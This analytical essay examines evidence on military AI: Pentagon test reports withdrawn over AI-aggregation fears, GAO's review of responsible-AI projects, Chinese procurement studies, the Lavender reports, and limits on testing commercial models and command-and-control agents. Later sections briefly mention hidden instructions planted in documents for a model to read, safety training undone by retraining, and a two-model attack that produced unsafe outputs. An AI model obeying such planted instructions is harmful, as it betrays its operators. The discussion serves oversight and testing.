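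The Pentagon's explanation was that adversaries could use AI "to compile disparate, unclassified data points into highly detailed vulnerability profiles". The argument has merit. For example, one year's report might mention that a radar loses range in heavy rain, another that a certain class of ship relies on that radar, and a third that replacement parts take months to arrive. Each fact alone is not much use to an enemy, but together they suggest when to attack and which damage would last. An analyst once had to read thousands of pages to connect such facts, but a language model can search those pages quickly and cheaply.

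This danger comes from combining the reports, so an official who reviews each one separately can't see it. The rules on classified information allow for such cases, but the Pentagon put the reports behind a login instead of classifying them.

The argument is stronger for future reports than for old ones, which any government has had up to 25 years to download. POGO has since posted its own archive, and found that on 17 August the files were still on the Pentagon's website for anyone who knew the addresses, because the office had removed only the links. Removing the links would do little to stop an adversary from finding the files, but it might keep a graduate student from learning that the reports exist.

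Critics also argue that the law does not allow this. If the annual report is classified or controlled, the office must at the same time send Congress a version that is "unclassified and does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls". A separate law requires the Pentagon to post online the reports it must send Congress. Greg Williams of POGO told Bloomberg, whose article The Straits Times reprinted, that he couldn't see how the Pentagon could avoid this language without going to Congress.

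Hiding reports of malfunctions could also get service members killed, Warren said in a statement quoted by The Straits Times. Officials tend to fix a fault sooner if voters and lawmakers know about it. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told Military Times it was "suspicious" that the Pentagon had gutted the office before asking for a very large increase in spending (*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). His suspicion doesn't prove a motive, and the security argument could be sincere even if the withdrawal is also convenient.

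The Pentagon's argument has no natural limit, which is probably the hardest objection for it to answer. Almost any information about a weapon, including budgets, photographs and congressional testimony, could be combined with other information. An office that took the danger seriously but still wanted to inform the public could remove particular details, mark each gap and leave the rest. Friendly readers can use AI on the reports too, for example to find a fault that recurs across programmes.

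Officials also took the reports offline briefly after the 11 September 2001 attacks, but news organisations still got printed copies. This time, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked for all the reports back and set a deadline of 26 August for answers. Military Times reported on 31 August that readers still needed the card, and by the autumn of 2026 there was no news of the reports' return. That could change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Jack Reed, who had called the cuts to the test office "reckless and damaging", as next in line to chair the Senate committee that oversees the Pentagon.

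### GAO's study of ten AI projects

On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a review of how the Pentagon applies its six tenets for responsible AI. GAO surveyed officials about ten of more than 300 projects. The ten included tools that identify targets, process surveillance and help with tactical decisions. Most teams had taken "at least initial steps" to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage.

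The answers are easy to misread, because several have both a worrying and an innocent explanation.

| What officials told GAO | Number | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in using the project in operations | 6 of 10 | The project is dangerous | The team looked for risks, as it should |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 of 10 | The team ignored the tenets | The project was at an early stage and the team had yet to revise them |
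| They didn't know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment | 3 of 10 | Nobody has planned to | Someone else has the plan |

The first row is the hardest to interpret. Six in ten projects carried known risks, but the other four may deserve more concern. Any tool that picks out targets has some operational risk, so a team that has identified none may not have looked for any.

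GAO also checked the department's progress on its 64 planned efforts for responsible AI, of which 29 remained incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times (2026). The division in charge had filled 3 of its 10 authorised posts as of February, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest while the AI office was restructuring. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that time.

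The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, but only eight days had passed.

### What an auditor can learn and what it can publish

GAO has a legal right to see agencies' records, so it doesn't need an invitation, as METR did from Anthropic. With that access, it can establish that something has not happened, while an outsider could report only that it is undocumented. When GAO reports that 29 efforts are unfinished, it has asked the people responsible and seen their records. Its figures for efforts and posts also cover the whole list, not a sample. They don't show whether the other 35 efforts achieved anything, since a department can finish an action by publishing guidance, even if nobody reads it.

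The public doesn't get everything an auditor learns. GAO usually shows an agency a draft before publication, and it changed its study of the test office after receiving the Pentagon's technical comments. Defence officials can also keep a finished audit from the public by labelling it, as they did with the F-35 report. An auditor may therefore know a targeting program's error rate but be unable to publish it. According to press accounts, the October review's findings cover oversight, staffing and whether teams followed the tenets, but not how often any of the ten tools picks the wrong target.

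Ten projects can support some conclusions. If an official claimed that every AI project at the Pentagon had requirements in line with the tenets, the four answers to the contrary would refute the claim. One counterexample would be enough, so this would hold even if GAO had chosen the worst ten projects it could find.

Ten projects are too few to show how common the problem is. If there are 300 projects in total, the share with requirements out of line could be anywhere from about 1 percent, if the four are the only ones, to 98 percent, if all 290 that GAO didn't ask about have the same problem. A random sample would have narrowed this range considerably, though four out of ten would still have given a 95 percent interval of roughly 12 to 74 percent. But ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026) describes ten selected uses of AI from ten parts of the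 department. Choosing one project from each part is a sensible way to see variety, but it gives an office with fifty AI projects no more weight than an office with two.

Another GAO review, published in 2026, gives some support to the idea that testing is a general difficulty. GAO examined 13 AI purchases by four agencies, including the Pentagon, and named early testing and continuous evaluation among six main areas of difficulty, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. GAO picked the four agencies partly because their efforts to buy AI were mature, so less experienced agencies may well do worse, but the sample is small and was not random.

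GAO could learn much more without exposing any single system. It could ask the same questions about all of the 300 or so projects, add how many had completed an operational test and how many had failed one, and publish only the totals. The test office did something similar in the cover letter to the public version of its 2021 report, where it disclosed that fewer than 10 percent of the 81 programmes it had evaluated were adequately protected against cyberattack. Congress and the public learned how widespread the problem was, and an enemy could not have used the figure to choose a target.

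## What can procurement records and press reports show about military AI?

Congress requires the Pentagon to report on how its weapons perform in tests. Researchers who study the Chinese military, or a secret programme in almost any country, rarely have anything comparable. They rely mostly on military procurement notices and on insiders who talk to journalists. Both can be good evidence, though often for a narrower claim than the one in the headline.

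### Five stages

When somebody writes that an army "has" an AI system, the system may have reached any of five stages.

| Stage | What has happened | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted | The army has asked for the system | Requests for proposals, strategies, officers' articles |
| Contracted | A supplier has agreed to provide it | Award notices, company announcements |
| Delivered | The army has received it | Acceptance records, audits, sometimes company accounts |
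| Fielded | Troops use it in operations | Photographs, captured equipment, insiders, official statements |
| Working | It does its job reliably in real conditions | Operational tests, records of errors, investigations on the ground |

Evidence that a system reached one stage is weak evidence that it reached the next. Suppose 60 percent of requests lead to a contract, 80 percent of contracts lead to a delivery, troops use half of the delivered systems, and half of those work. Then 100 requests would lead to 12 working systems in use. Outsiders don't know the real rates for any large military.

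An army can also skip a stage of procurement. It may never sign a contract for software it writes itself, and it may leave no purchase record when it downloads an open-weight model. The absence of a procurement notice is therefore poor evidence that an army doesn't have a system.

### What China's military bought in 2020

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has published three large studies of Chinese military procurement. The earliest, *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), used 66,207 records from April to November 2020 that China's military (the People's Liberation Army, or PLA) and state-owned defence companies had published. The purchases ranged from toilet seats to combat drones.

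| Step | Records left |
|---|---|
| All procurement records | 66,207 |
| Announcements of equipment contracts | 21,086 |
| Those open to the public | 18,354 |
| Those with one of 14 keywords in the name, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" or "learning" | 523 |
| Those that people judged to concern AI or autonomy | 343 |

The 343 contracts make up 1.9 percent of the public contracts. Among contracts that the PLA's five service branches themselves awarded, the share was 5 percent.

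Fedasiuk and colleagues then sorted the contracts by use. Vehicles had the most, with 121, followed by intelligence and surveillance with 63. As a check, they had Elicit, an AI research assistant, label the contracts too. It agreed with them 50 percent of the time, and 62 percent after one researcher reviewed the disagreements and changed some labels. With agreement this modest, the breakdown is best read as a rough ranking. The definition of AI was also broad. Suppliers and buyers described nearly all the vehicles as "intelligent", but the researchers couldn't tell what that meant or whether it involved machine learning.

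The best-known figure in "Harnessed Lightning" is that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The report multiplies the PLA's estimated equipment budget of $86 billion by 1.9 percent. It calls the result a floor because the most expensive AI projects are probably classified.

But 1.9 percent is a share of contracts, not of money. If an AI contract costs half as much as other contracts on average, the same calculation gives roughly $800 million. The 205 contracts with a stated price total only about $49 million. (A note in the study gives this sum as 3.5 billion yuan, which is about ten times too much and apparently a slip.) If the other 138 cost the same on average, and buying continued at the same pace all year, the year's total would be about $123 million. So more than nine tenths of the $1.6 billion is an inference about purchases that outsiders haven't seen. The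 $1.6 billion estimate may well be right, since one large classified programme could cost more than all the visible contracts together, but the records don't establish it as a minimum.

The records give some idea of how much the PLA hides. About a quarter of all the notices were confidential or secret, including roughly one in eight equipment awards and over half of the formal statements of requirements. The higher share for requirements makes sense, because they reveal what an army lacks. AI's share of all the awards in the collection would be 1.6 percent if none of the classified awards involved AI, and about 15 percent if all of them did.

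### Who sells AI to the PLA

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) studied who sells AI to China's military. They collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. They searched by keyword and also used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, to classify each candidate against a written definition. A person resolved disagreements between the two methods. The model also extracted the winners and prices, and people checked a subset of the results.

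The notices named 1,560 winners. The researchers credited subsidiaries' wins to their parent companies, then looked closely at the 338 winners with at least two contracts. Of these, 243 were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that don't report being owned by the state. They won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. But among contracts that gave a price, state-owned companies won $243 million worth and nontraditional vendors won $101 million. Someone could therefore cite accurate figures from the study to argue either that private firms now lead or that state firms still do.

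The label "nontraditional" depends on what companies disclose about themselves. iFlytek Digital, the most successful vendor in the group with 20 contracts, was a subsidiary of iFlytek until 2021. iFlytek is a speech-recognition company with links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and its executives reportedly kept a stake in iFlytek Digital through the new owners. McFaul and colleagues accept that many of the vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

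They also found that nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts they bid for and state-owned companies won 63 percent, which they think challenges the idea that state firms face little competition. The comparison is weaker than it looks because, as they point out, each notice names at most three bidders. A more serious problem is that the figures cover only organisations that won at least twice, so they leave out a small firm that bid twenty times and always lost.

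Trends need similar care. A set of notices from January to April 2023 is missing, so the researchers compared the last eight months of each year. The count rose from 1,039 to 1,249, which is 20 percent, though they give it as 16. The later study's total is not directly comparable with the 2020 figure, because the later study covered services as well as equipment and used a much longer list of keywords. It found 2,857 contracts, about 119 a month, compared with 343 in 2020, about 43 a month. Some of this near-tripling is probably real, but the two totals are not enough to tell how much.

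### What the PLA asked for

Requests for proposals reveal more about a system's purpose than contract awards do, because bidders have to know what to build. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. The researchers found them with keywords and a language model, used a model to translate them, and read a large subset themselves, consulting the Chinese text. One request was for a deepfake system with a searchable library of fake samples, drawing on material in at least ten languages. Another was for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

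Probasco and colleagues don't count requests by technique or task, because some are too vague to classify and others cover several tasks. A reader can learn that some PLA unit wanted a deepfake system, but not whether such requests were common. Individual words can also be ambiguous. In requests about space, the Chinese word for "target" can also mean an object that someone only wants to observe, and "algorithm" may refer to ordinary orbital mechanics. The researchers included these doubtful cases.

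The researchers' reading of the requests is also hard to check. The requests are no longer online, and the researchers don't cite individual documents because they are sensitive, though they invite readers to write to them with questions. For the 2020 contracts, by contrast, CSET published the raw data on GitHub.

The two later studies cover the same years, and there were about three requests for every award. This does not mean that one request in three succeeds, because some awards answered requests from before 2023, some requests may have led to secret awards, and a single request can produce several notices.

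### How the records mislead

The largest gap in procurement records is classified purchases, which are not a random sample of what a military buys. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for a major weapons system among more than 9,000 Chinese requests. China is certainly buying major weapons, so those purchases must be missing from public notices.

Public procurement requests over-represent small experiments by new suppliers. The PLA posted these requests largely to reach companies it hadn't worked with before. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. McFaul and colleagues add that winning a public contract can lead to others that are open only by invitation. A supplier may therefore drop out of the public record just as its work becomes important, and a researcher could easily assume that it had failed.

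Keyword searches can return contracts unrelated to AI and miss contracts that involve it. In the 2020 study, about a third of the contracts that matched a keyword had nothing to do with AI, such as purchases for military education that matched "learning". People could remove those by reading them. Missed contracts are harder to find, because 17,831 contracts matched no keyword and some had vague or partly masked names. Reading a random sample of these would give an estimate of how many involved AI. If 2 out of 200 did, that would suggest about 180 missed contracts, which would increase the study's count by about half. With only two cases, though, the true figure could be much lower or several times higher.

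The PLA also chooses which procurement notices to publish. A false notice is harder to sustain than a false press release, since real companies will bid on it and expect to be paid. But a government that knows foreign analysts are reading can advertise strengths and omit weaknesses. It can also stop publishing. If the PLA moved half of its AI notices behind a login, a researcher's count would fall by half even if the military were buying more AI.

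### A pack of robot dogs

In November 2024, China's People's Liberation Army invited bids for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout together for threats and clear explosives. Reuters described the tender in an article, reprinted by BusinessWorld, that reviewed hundreds of procurement records, patents and research papers.

The tender is good evidence that some part of the PLA wanted such robots, so "China's army wants robot dogs that scout in packs" is a fair summary. The evidence doesn't show that the army has them, because Reuters could not tell whether anyone fulfilled the tender. Chinese state media have released pictures of armed robot dogs, made by the company Unitree, in military drills, but those drills took place earlier, and the pictures don't show whether the dogs can find their own way or coordinate with each other. Whether such a pack would work is unknown.

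Makers' claims about a military AI system may not show how well it works. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University wrote that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that the same work would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters couldn't verify this. Even if the timing is exact, it measures the system's speed and not the quality of its assessments.

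### The DeepSeek tenders

In October 2025, the Jamestown Foundation, a defence think tank in Washington, published *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months for tools based on DeepSeek's models. They acknowledge that notices for military AI are few on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day.

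Reuters received the report early and tried to check it. It saw a dozen tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek, but could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen (Taipei Times, 2025). It also could not confirm Cheung's statement that the PLA was turning more often to contractors that claim to use only Chinese hardware.

This is no reason to think the remaining tenders are false, because notices disappear and two people searching a large platform will find different things. CSET researchers have also read such requests. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick quote one from August 2025 for a DeepSeek-based system that would translate, answer questions and analyse flight paths. It is now well established that PLA units have asked for DeepSeek.

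It is less clear whether they use it. In the same piece, McFaul and Bresnick write that their findings "show that the PLA is deploying those models for military use cases", but the documents they quote are all requests. Near the end, they concede that their data doesn't allow comprehensive claims about adoption. They were arguing for tighter limits on chip exports, which Congress was then considering, and the stronger wording suited that argument. The limits may still be good policy, since a military that repeatedly asks for something will probably get some of it.

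Some of the more useful evidence about how well military AI performs comes from Chinese military researchers who have doubts about it. Cheung and Lau cite papers that mention uneven response times, tests on samples too small to be reliable, and a smaller model that sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. These researchers have less reason to exaggerate than a company selling a product. But their papers describe trials and proposals rather than actual use in a command post.

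### What insiders said about Lavender

People who have used a system can describe stages that purchase notices don't cover. The best-known recent example is Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation that the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call released on 3 April 2024. It describes a program of that name that the Israeli army used in Gaza to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as possible bombing targets.

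+972 Magazine interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war and had first-hand involvement with AI that generated targets. The officers said that one such system, Lavender, marked as many as 37,000 people. The magazine reports that the army relied on Lavender almost completely in the first weeks of the war, and that officers could adopt its lists without having to check why a person was listed.

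Some of the claims come from fewer than six sources. In the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, the most quoted detail comes from only one, who described normally spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. Other officers may have taken more or less time.

The claimed error rate has a similar history. According to Ynet, the sources said that an intelligence unit had checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and concluded that it was 90 percent accurate, after which the army approved its extensive use. GZERO Media's retelling states that Lavender "is known to have a 10% error rate", but outsiders know only that some officers reported such a check.

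If the rate is right and applies to everybody on the list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked by mistake. But the size of the sample isn't public. If the unit checked 100 names and found 90 correct, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 83 to 94 percent, which means between 2,200 and 6,300 people were wrongly marked. A checker who compared Lavender's output with the army's own files would also miss any mistake already in those files. And the figure doesn't show how many of the wrongly marked people the army attacked, since a mark made someone a possible target but didn't necessarily lead to a strike.

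### What the army denied

The army replied the same evening. The Washington Times (2024) quotes the army as denying that it uses an AI system to identify terrorist operatives. In a statement to The Guardian, partly reproduced in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the army called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people.

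The two accounts agree on more than the headlines suggested. Both sides accept that Lavender exists and that it brings together intelligence about people the army regards as militants. They disagree about whether it classifies people as militants and about how carefully officers checked targets. Part of this disagreement may be about wording. A program that compares people's data with those of known members and ranks them by similarity could be described as either a database or an AI system. The army could also have had a written rule that officers must examine every target, and tired officers could have ignored it.

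There is strong evidence that the army fielded something called Lavender, because the officers and the army agree that it did. There is also separate evidence that somebody wanted such a tool. In 2021, the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, published a book under a pen name that argued for a machine that would generate thousands of potential targets. The only evidence on whether Lavender worked, and how far officers deferred to it, is the six accounts. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the army opens its systems.

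### When ten reports are one

Several of the many articles about Lavender rely on the same six officers, so the amount of coverage can make the claims seem better confirmed than they are. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) drew on +972's report, and Democracy Now! interviewed its author. UPI (2024) credited The Guardian with finding that Israel had used an AI database to identify 37,000 alleged Hamas targets, but +972 had shared the officers' accounts with The Guardian (Fortune, 2024). The Guardian's decision to publish gives some reassurance that the officers exist and said these things, but it doesn't make their claims any more likely to be true.

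The officers may not be fully independent of one another either. For example, if each had a 20 percent chance of being wrong about Lavender's accuracy, the chance that all six were wrong would be 0.2<sup>6</sup>, or about 1 in 16,000, if they learned it separately. It would still be 20 percent if they all heard it at one briefing. Readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth, because details about how the officers learned it might also identify them.

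Evidence from other people helps only if it concerns the same claim. According to Ynet, three Israeli intelligence officials told The New York Times that Israel uses facial recognition in Gaza. They may well be different people from the Lavender sources, but facial recognition is a different technology. Their account makes it more plausible that the army uses AI in Gaza, but it doesn't support the figures of 20 seconds or 90 percent. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army uses there rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. How much this finding adds about Lavender depends on how much of it rests on evidence other than the same interviews.

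Better evidence would have to come from other sources. Approval logs would show how long officers spent on each name. The record of the accuracy check would give the sample size and what the checkers compared. Investigators could estimate Lavender's errors without the army's help by visiting strike sites, identifying the dead and asking about them, though they would need to know which strikes began with Lavender. Testimony from an officer in a unit that had no contact with the six officers would also help.

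Jamestown, Reuters and CSET all read PLA tender notices, so they can correct one another's translations and counts, but a misleading notice would mislead all three. Fedasiuk and colleagues sometimes compared an award notice with the winner's own press release, which makes it more certain that a contract exists but doesn't show that the goods were delivered. For the robot dogs, audited company accounts recording the sale would be evidence of delivery. A soldier's complaint in a military newspaper that the dogs kept losing each other in tall grass would be evidence about whether they work.

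## Do public tests of a commercial model hold for its military version?

The US military also uses language models that anyone can buy. An outsider who can't query the military version can test the commercial one or read its system card. Whether those results hold for the military version depends on how the two differ, and most public information about the differences comes from officials' remarks, unnamed sources and a lawsuit.

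### What is known about the military versions

Commercial models run on both unclassified and classified military networks. GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work, serves more than three million Defense Department employees. The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agreement for the portal, signed in February 2026, lifted many of the usual limits on use but kept some safeguards. Google and xAI had made similar deals. On 31 August, officials announced that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined Google's Gemini on the portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

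Pentagon staff use classified networks for work such as mission planning and targeting. In February, Anthropic's Claude was the only chatbot from a big AI company available on them. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors it allows on its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

Claude worked partly inside the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that organises satellite imagery, drone footage and other intelligence. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because it would not drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Anthropic's products.

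The table separates what officials have said since then from what unnamed people have told reporters. It draws on Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*, Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) and The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*.

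| Question | Officials | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Did Maven use Claude to find targets? | Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said Maven's work had moved off Anthropic's models, which implies that it once ran on them | Maven's data went into Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying potential targets |
| Has Claude left Maven? | Michael, 10 September: yes, "months ago" | It was still in use there in late September |
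| Has the Pentagon stopped using Claude? | A spokesperson, October: it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". Michael, 20 November: not for "war activities" | Staff went on using it throughout the dispute |
| Will companies train models on classified data? | No statement in these reports | One defence official: the Pentagon is discussing it, and would try unclassified data first |

Michael and the BBC's sources can't both be entirely right about Maven, unless the main work had moved while some users still had the old model. Michael had an interest in showing that the move was going well. The BBC's sources included contractors and former officials, some of whom may have had old information. Michael's answer in November is also narrower than the spokesperson's in October. When CNBC asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he listed things it did not use Claude for, so some harmless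 office use is still possible. The safest reading is that Claude is out of military operations, but outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon has stopped using it completely.

The legal fight has revealed a little about the military version. A federal appeals court upheld one of two supply-chain designations on 25 September, after a California judge had struck down the other. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the case concerned a model called ClaudeGov. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov after deployment, but the court still thought it important that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The judges also cited the model's past refusals to do government tasks, which Anthropic later fixed. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul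 dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, so the ruling could still change.

A researcher who had carefully studied Claude's system card to understand Maven would, by the autumn, have been reading about the wrong model.

### Seven differences

Suppose a system card reports a score of 95 percent on questions about long documents, and an intelligence unit uses the same company's model to summarise its reports. The unit's version may differ from the tested one in its weights, instructions, safeguards, data, tools, operators and adversaries.

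If the two versions have the same weights, a public test score is a fair guide to the military model itself under the conditions of the test. Outsiders can't confirm that the weights match, because the comparison that exposed altered Llama models on commercial services needs answers from both copies. Training on classified data would change the weights. The model would probably keep most of the skills it had shown in public, but safety training is more fragile, and a little further training can undo it. The weights may also change often. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release, which also leaves very little time for testing.

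Companies and agencies can give a model standing instructions that users never see. These affect its behaviour more than its capabilities. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that changing a prompt template can alter a system's behaviour even if the model itself is unchanged. A military unit might instruct the model to give its best guess when a report is ambiguous, whereas the public version would express uncertainty. A public test score is more likely to hold for the military version if it changed little when the tester tried several sets of instructions.

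Public test results on refusals carry over least to a military version, partly because "relaxed limits" can mean two things. A company can change its contract to permit more uses without altering the software. It can also remove filters or retrain the model to refuse less. News reports seldom make clear which has happened. A refusal that counts as a success in a public safety test could also be a failure for a military user. For dangerous capabilities, public tests of a version without safeguards are probably the closest match.

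A model's error rate can vary greatly with the data it is tested on. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which leading models made things up in about 27 to 85 percent of their answers to short factual questions. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Still, given that range, a model that scores 95 percent on public documents shouldn't be expected to score 95 percent on intercepted radio messages full of code names. It may have been trained on the public documents or similar ones, but it won't have been trained on the intercepts. The ranking of models might change less than their scores when the data changes, but this is a guess.

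The tools available to a model may make the military version either weaker or stronger than the public one. One official told Vincent in September that GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents or connect the model to an inbox, and that work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. That is one person's impression, and it compares different models as well as different tools. Maven could supply a model with drone footage that the public doesn't have. A public test with ordinary office tools could therefore overstate what a model does on GenAI.mil and understate what it does in Maven.

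A public test of a model by itself doesn't measure how well people check its answers before acting on them. Kane and Chaudhry, citing The Washington Post, write that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. One officer checking them all without a break would have had 86 seconds for each, and ten officers on duty at all times would have had about 14 minutes. The public doesn't know how many people checked the targets or how they did it, and both affect how many mistakes get caught. An attentive analyst catches many of a model's mistakes, but a tired one may approve a confident, wrong recommendation with precise coordinates.

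Finally, an enemy will try to make the system fail. He could plant a false report, or hide an instruction to the model in a document he expects it to read. If public testers have found an attack that works on the commercial model, it is sensible to assume that it also works on the military version until someone shows otherwise. Their failure to find one is only weak evidence that the military version is secure, because the enemy has more time and more to gain, and he can buy the commercial version to practise on.

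If public tests find a skill or weakness in the commercial model, it is worth taking seriously in the military version too. Applying a public error rate, or a finding that some behaviour is absent, to the military version requires an argument for why the seven differences don't matter in that case.

### The review of 240 testing practices

Richard and colleagues studied whether the military's own testers could make such an argument for AI agents that help with command and control, the work of directing forces and adjusting their orders as events unfold. Most of the researchers took part through the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly from the US, British and NATO militaries, and interviewed about a dozen experts found through personal contacts. For each practice, they asked what testers have to assume about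 a system for the result to be meaningful.

They found eight assumptions, in four clusters, and concluded that agents weaken all of them. The examples in the last column are adapted from their invented scenarios.

| Cluster | What testers assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Similar cases lead to similar behaviour, so one case can stand for many | Moving a repair unit and moving the unit that screens the main attack both count as "reassignments". Testers try only the harmless one |
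| Specifiability | Testers know what inputs the system will receive | The agent chooses which ships' sensors to consult |
| Specifiability | The list of connected systems is fixed | An ally's system joins after certification |
| Stability | Repeated trials show the same underlying process | Two staffs give it the same problem and get different plans |
| Stability | A result stays valid until somebody declares a change | The agent's memory passes its own guesses to the next watch as if they were observations |
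| Stability | The goal stays the same | It reorders priorities, and nobody can tell whether it has responded to new intelligence or misread the commander |
| Composability | Parts that work alone will work together | Separate agents plan supply, strikes and surveillance, each with a different timetable |
| Supervisability | A person can understand the system and step in | Recommendations arrive faster than an officer can read them |

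In the memory example, the model and software have not changed since the test, so no rule requires another test. But the agent behaves differently because its memory now holds months of its own conclusions.

It is also hard to predict how reliably an agent will complete a long chain of steps from how reliably it completes each one. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete 50 steps without a mistake only about 60 percent of the time. In practice one bad step affects the next, so the true rate could be well above or below that, and a tester has to run the whole chain many times to measure it.

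Combining agents can also create risks that none of them has alone. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models each complied with less than 3 percent of an attacker's requests, but the attacker got unsafe results 43 percent of the time by using them together. The experiment did not involve a military system, but the same thing could happen wherever one agent passes work to another.

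Richard and colleagues organise this with an assurance case, which has three parts. The claim is what must be true for the system to be acceptable. The evidence is what testers observed. The argument is the reasoning that connects evidence from the test to a claim about the fielded system. They conclude that the argument is the weakest part for agents. A test team can follow every procedure, record honest results and still have no good reason to expect the same behaviour in the field.

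They still see a use for testing, but recommend replacing broad claims, such as "the planning agent is reliable", with narrow ones that a tester might be able to defend, such as: "When planning fuel deliveries in this region, from these six data sources, the agent kept within its limits in 290 of 300 runs, and separate software blocks any order above a set size." That claim would no longer hold if the agent gained a seventh source. Testers could also keep a frozen copy of the certified system and feed it a sample of live inputs to see how far the fielded system has drifted from it. A commander would then have to keep deciding whether to field the agent. Many of these methods are immature, and those from other fields are untested in command and control.

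Richard and colleagues acknowledge that their review describes only the documented record, and that classified programmes may already have filled the gaps. Formal documents also leave out much of what experienced testers do by habit. The researchers ran no tests, and mostly inferred the methods' weaknesses from the properties of agents. They also didn't assess methods for checking human supervision, although officials mention that safeguard most. They make a good case that the published methods lack an argument, but this doesn't show that the Pentagon lacks one.

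### The promise about Agent Network

On 25 June 2026, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The Pentagon's AI office leads the project with three regional commands, and Palantir and a smaller firm, Lumbra, supply technology. In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" of the network throughout development and fielding.

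Here is how that promise looks as an assurance case:

| Part | What the announcement contains | What a reader would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Testing will be rigorous; the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" | A standard it could fail, such as how often it may leave out an important fact |
| Evidence | The promise, and the names of the project's partners | Who tested it, in what conditions, and what happened |
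| Argument | None | Why a result from an exercise would hold in a war, after the agents' data, tools and memory have changed |

The agents can influence which targets are struck without selecting them. If they detect 500 developments and present five options, the commander makes the decision, but only among those five. An agent that missed a hospital, or a better option that involved no strike, would still affect the outcome. A useful test would therefore count what the agents left out and record how often commanders reject the options they see. Almost universal approval could mean that the system is very good or that the officers have stopped checking.

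There is little other evidence. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations across its priority AI projects, which include Agent Network. They add that the January strategy created a board with the power to waive testing requirements not set by statute, though that doesn't mean it waived any for Agent Network. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), an intelligence security official from outside the programme acknowledged that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge. The official was describing agents across the department, where staff can build their own. The GAO similarly found that three of ten AI project teams didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment, although nobody has said that Agent Network was among the ten.

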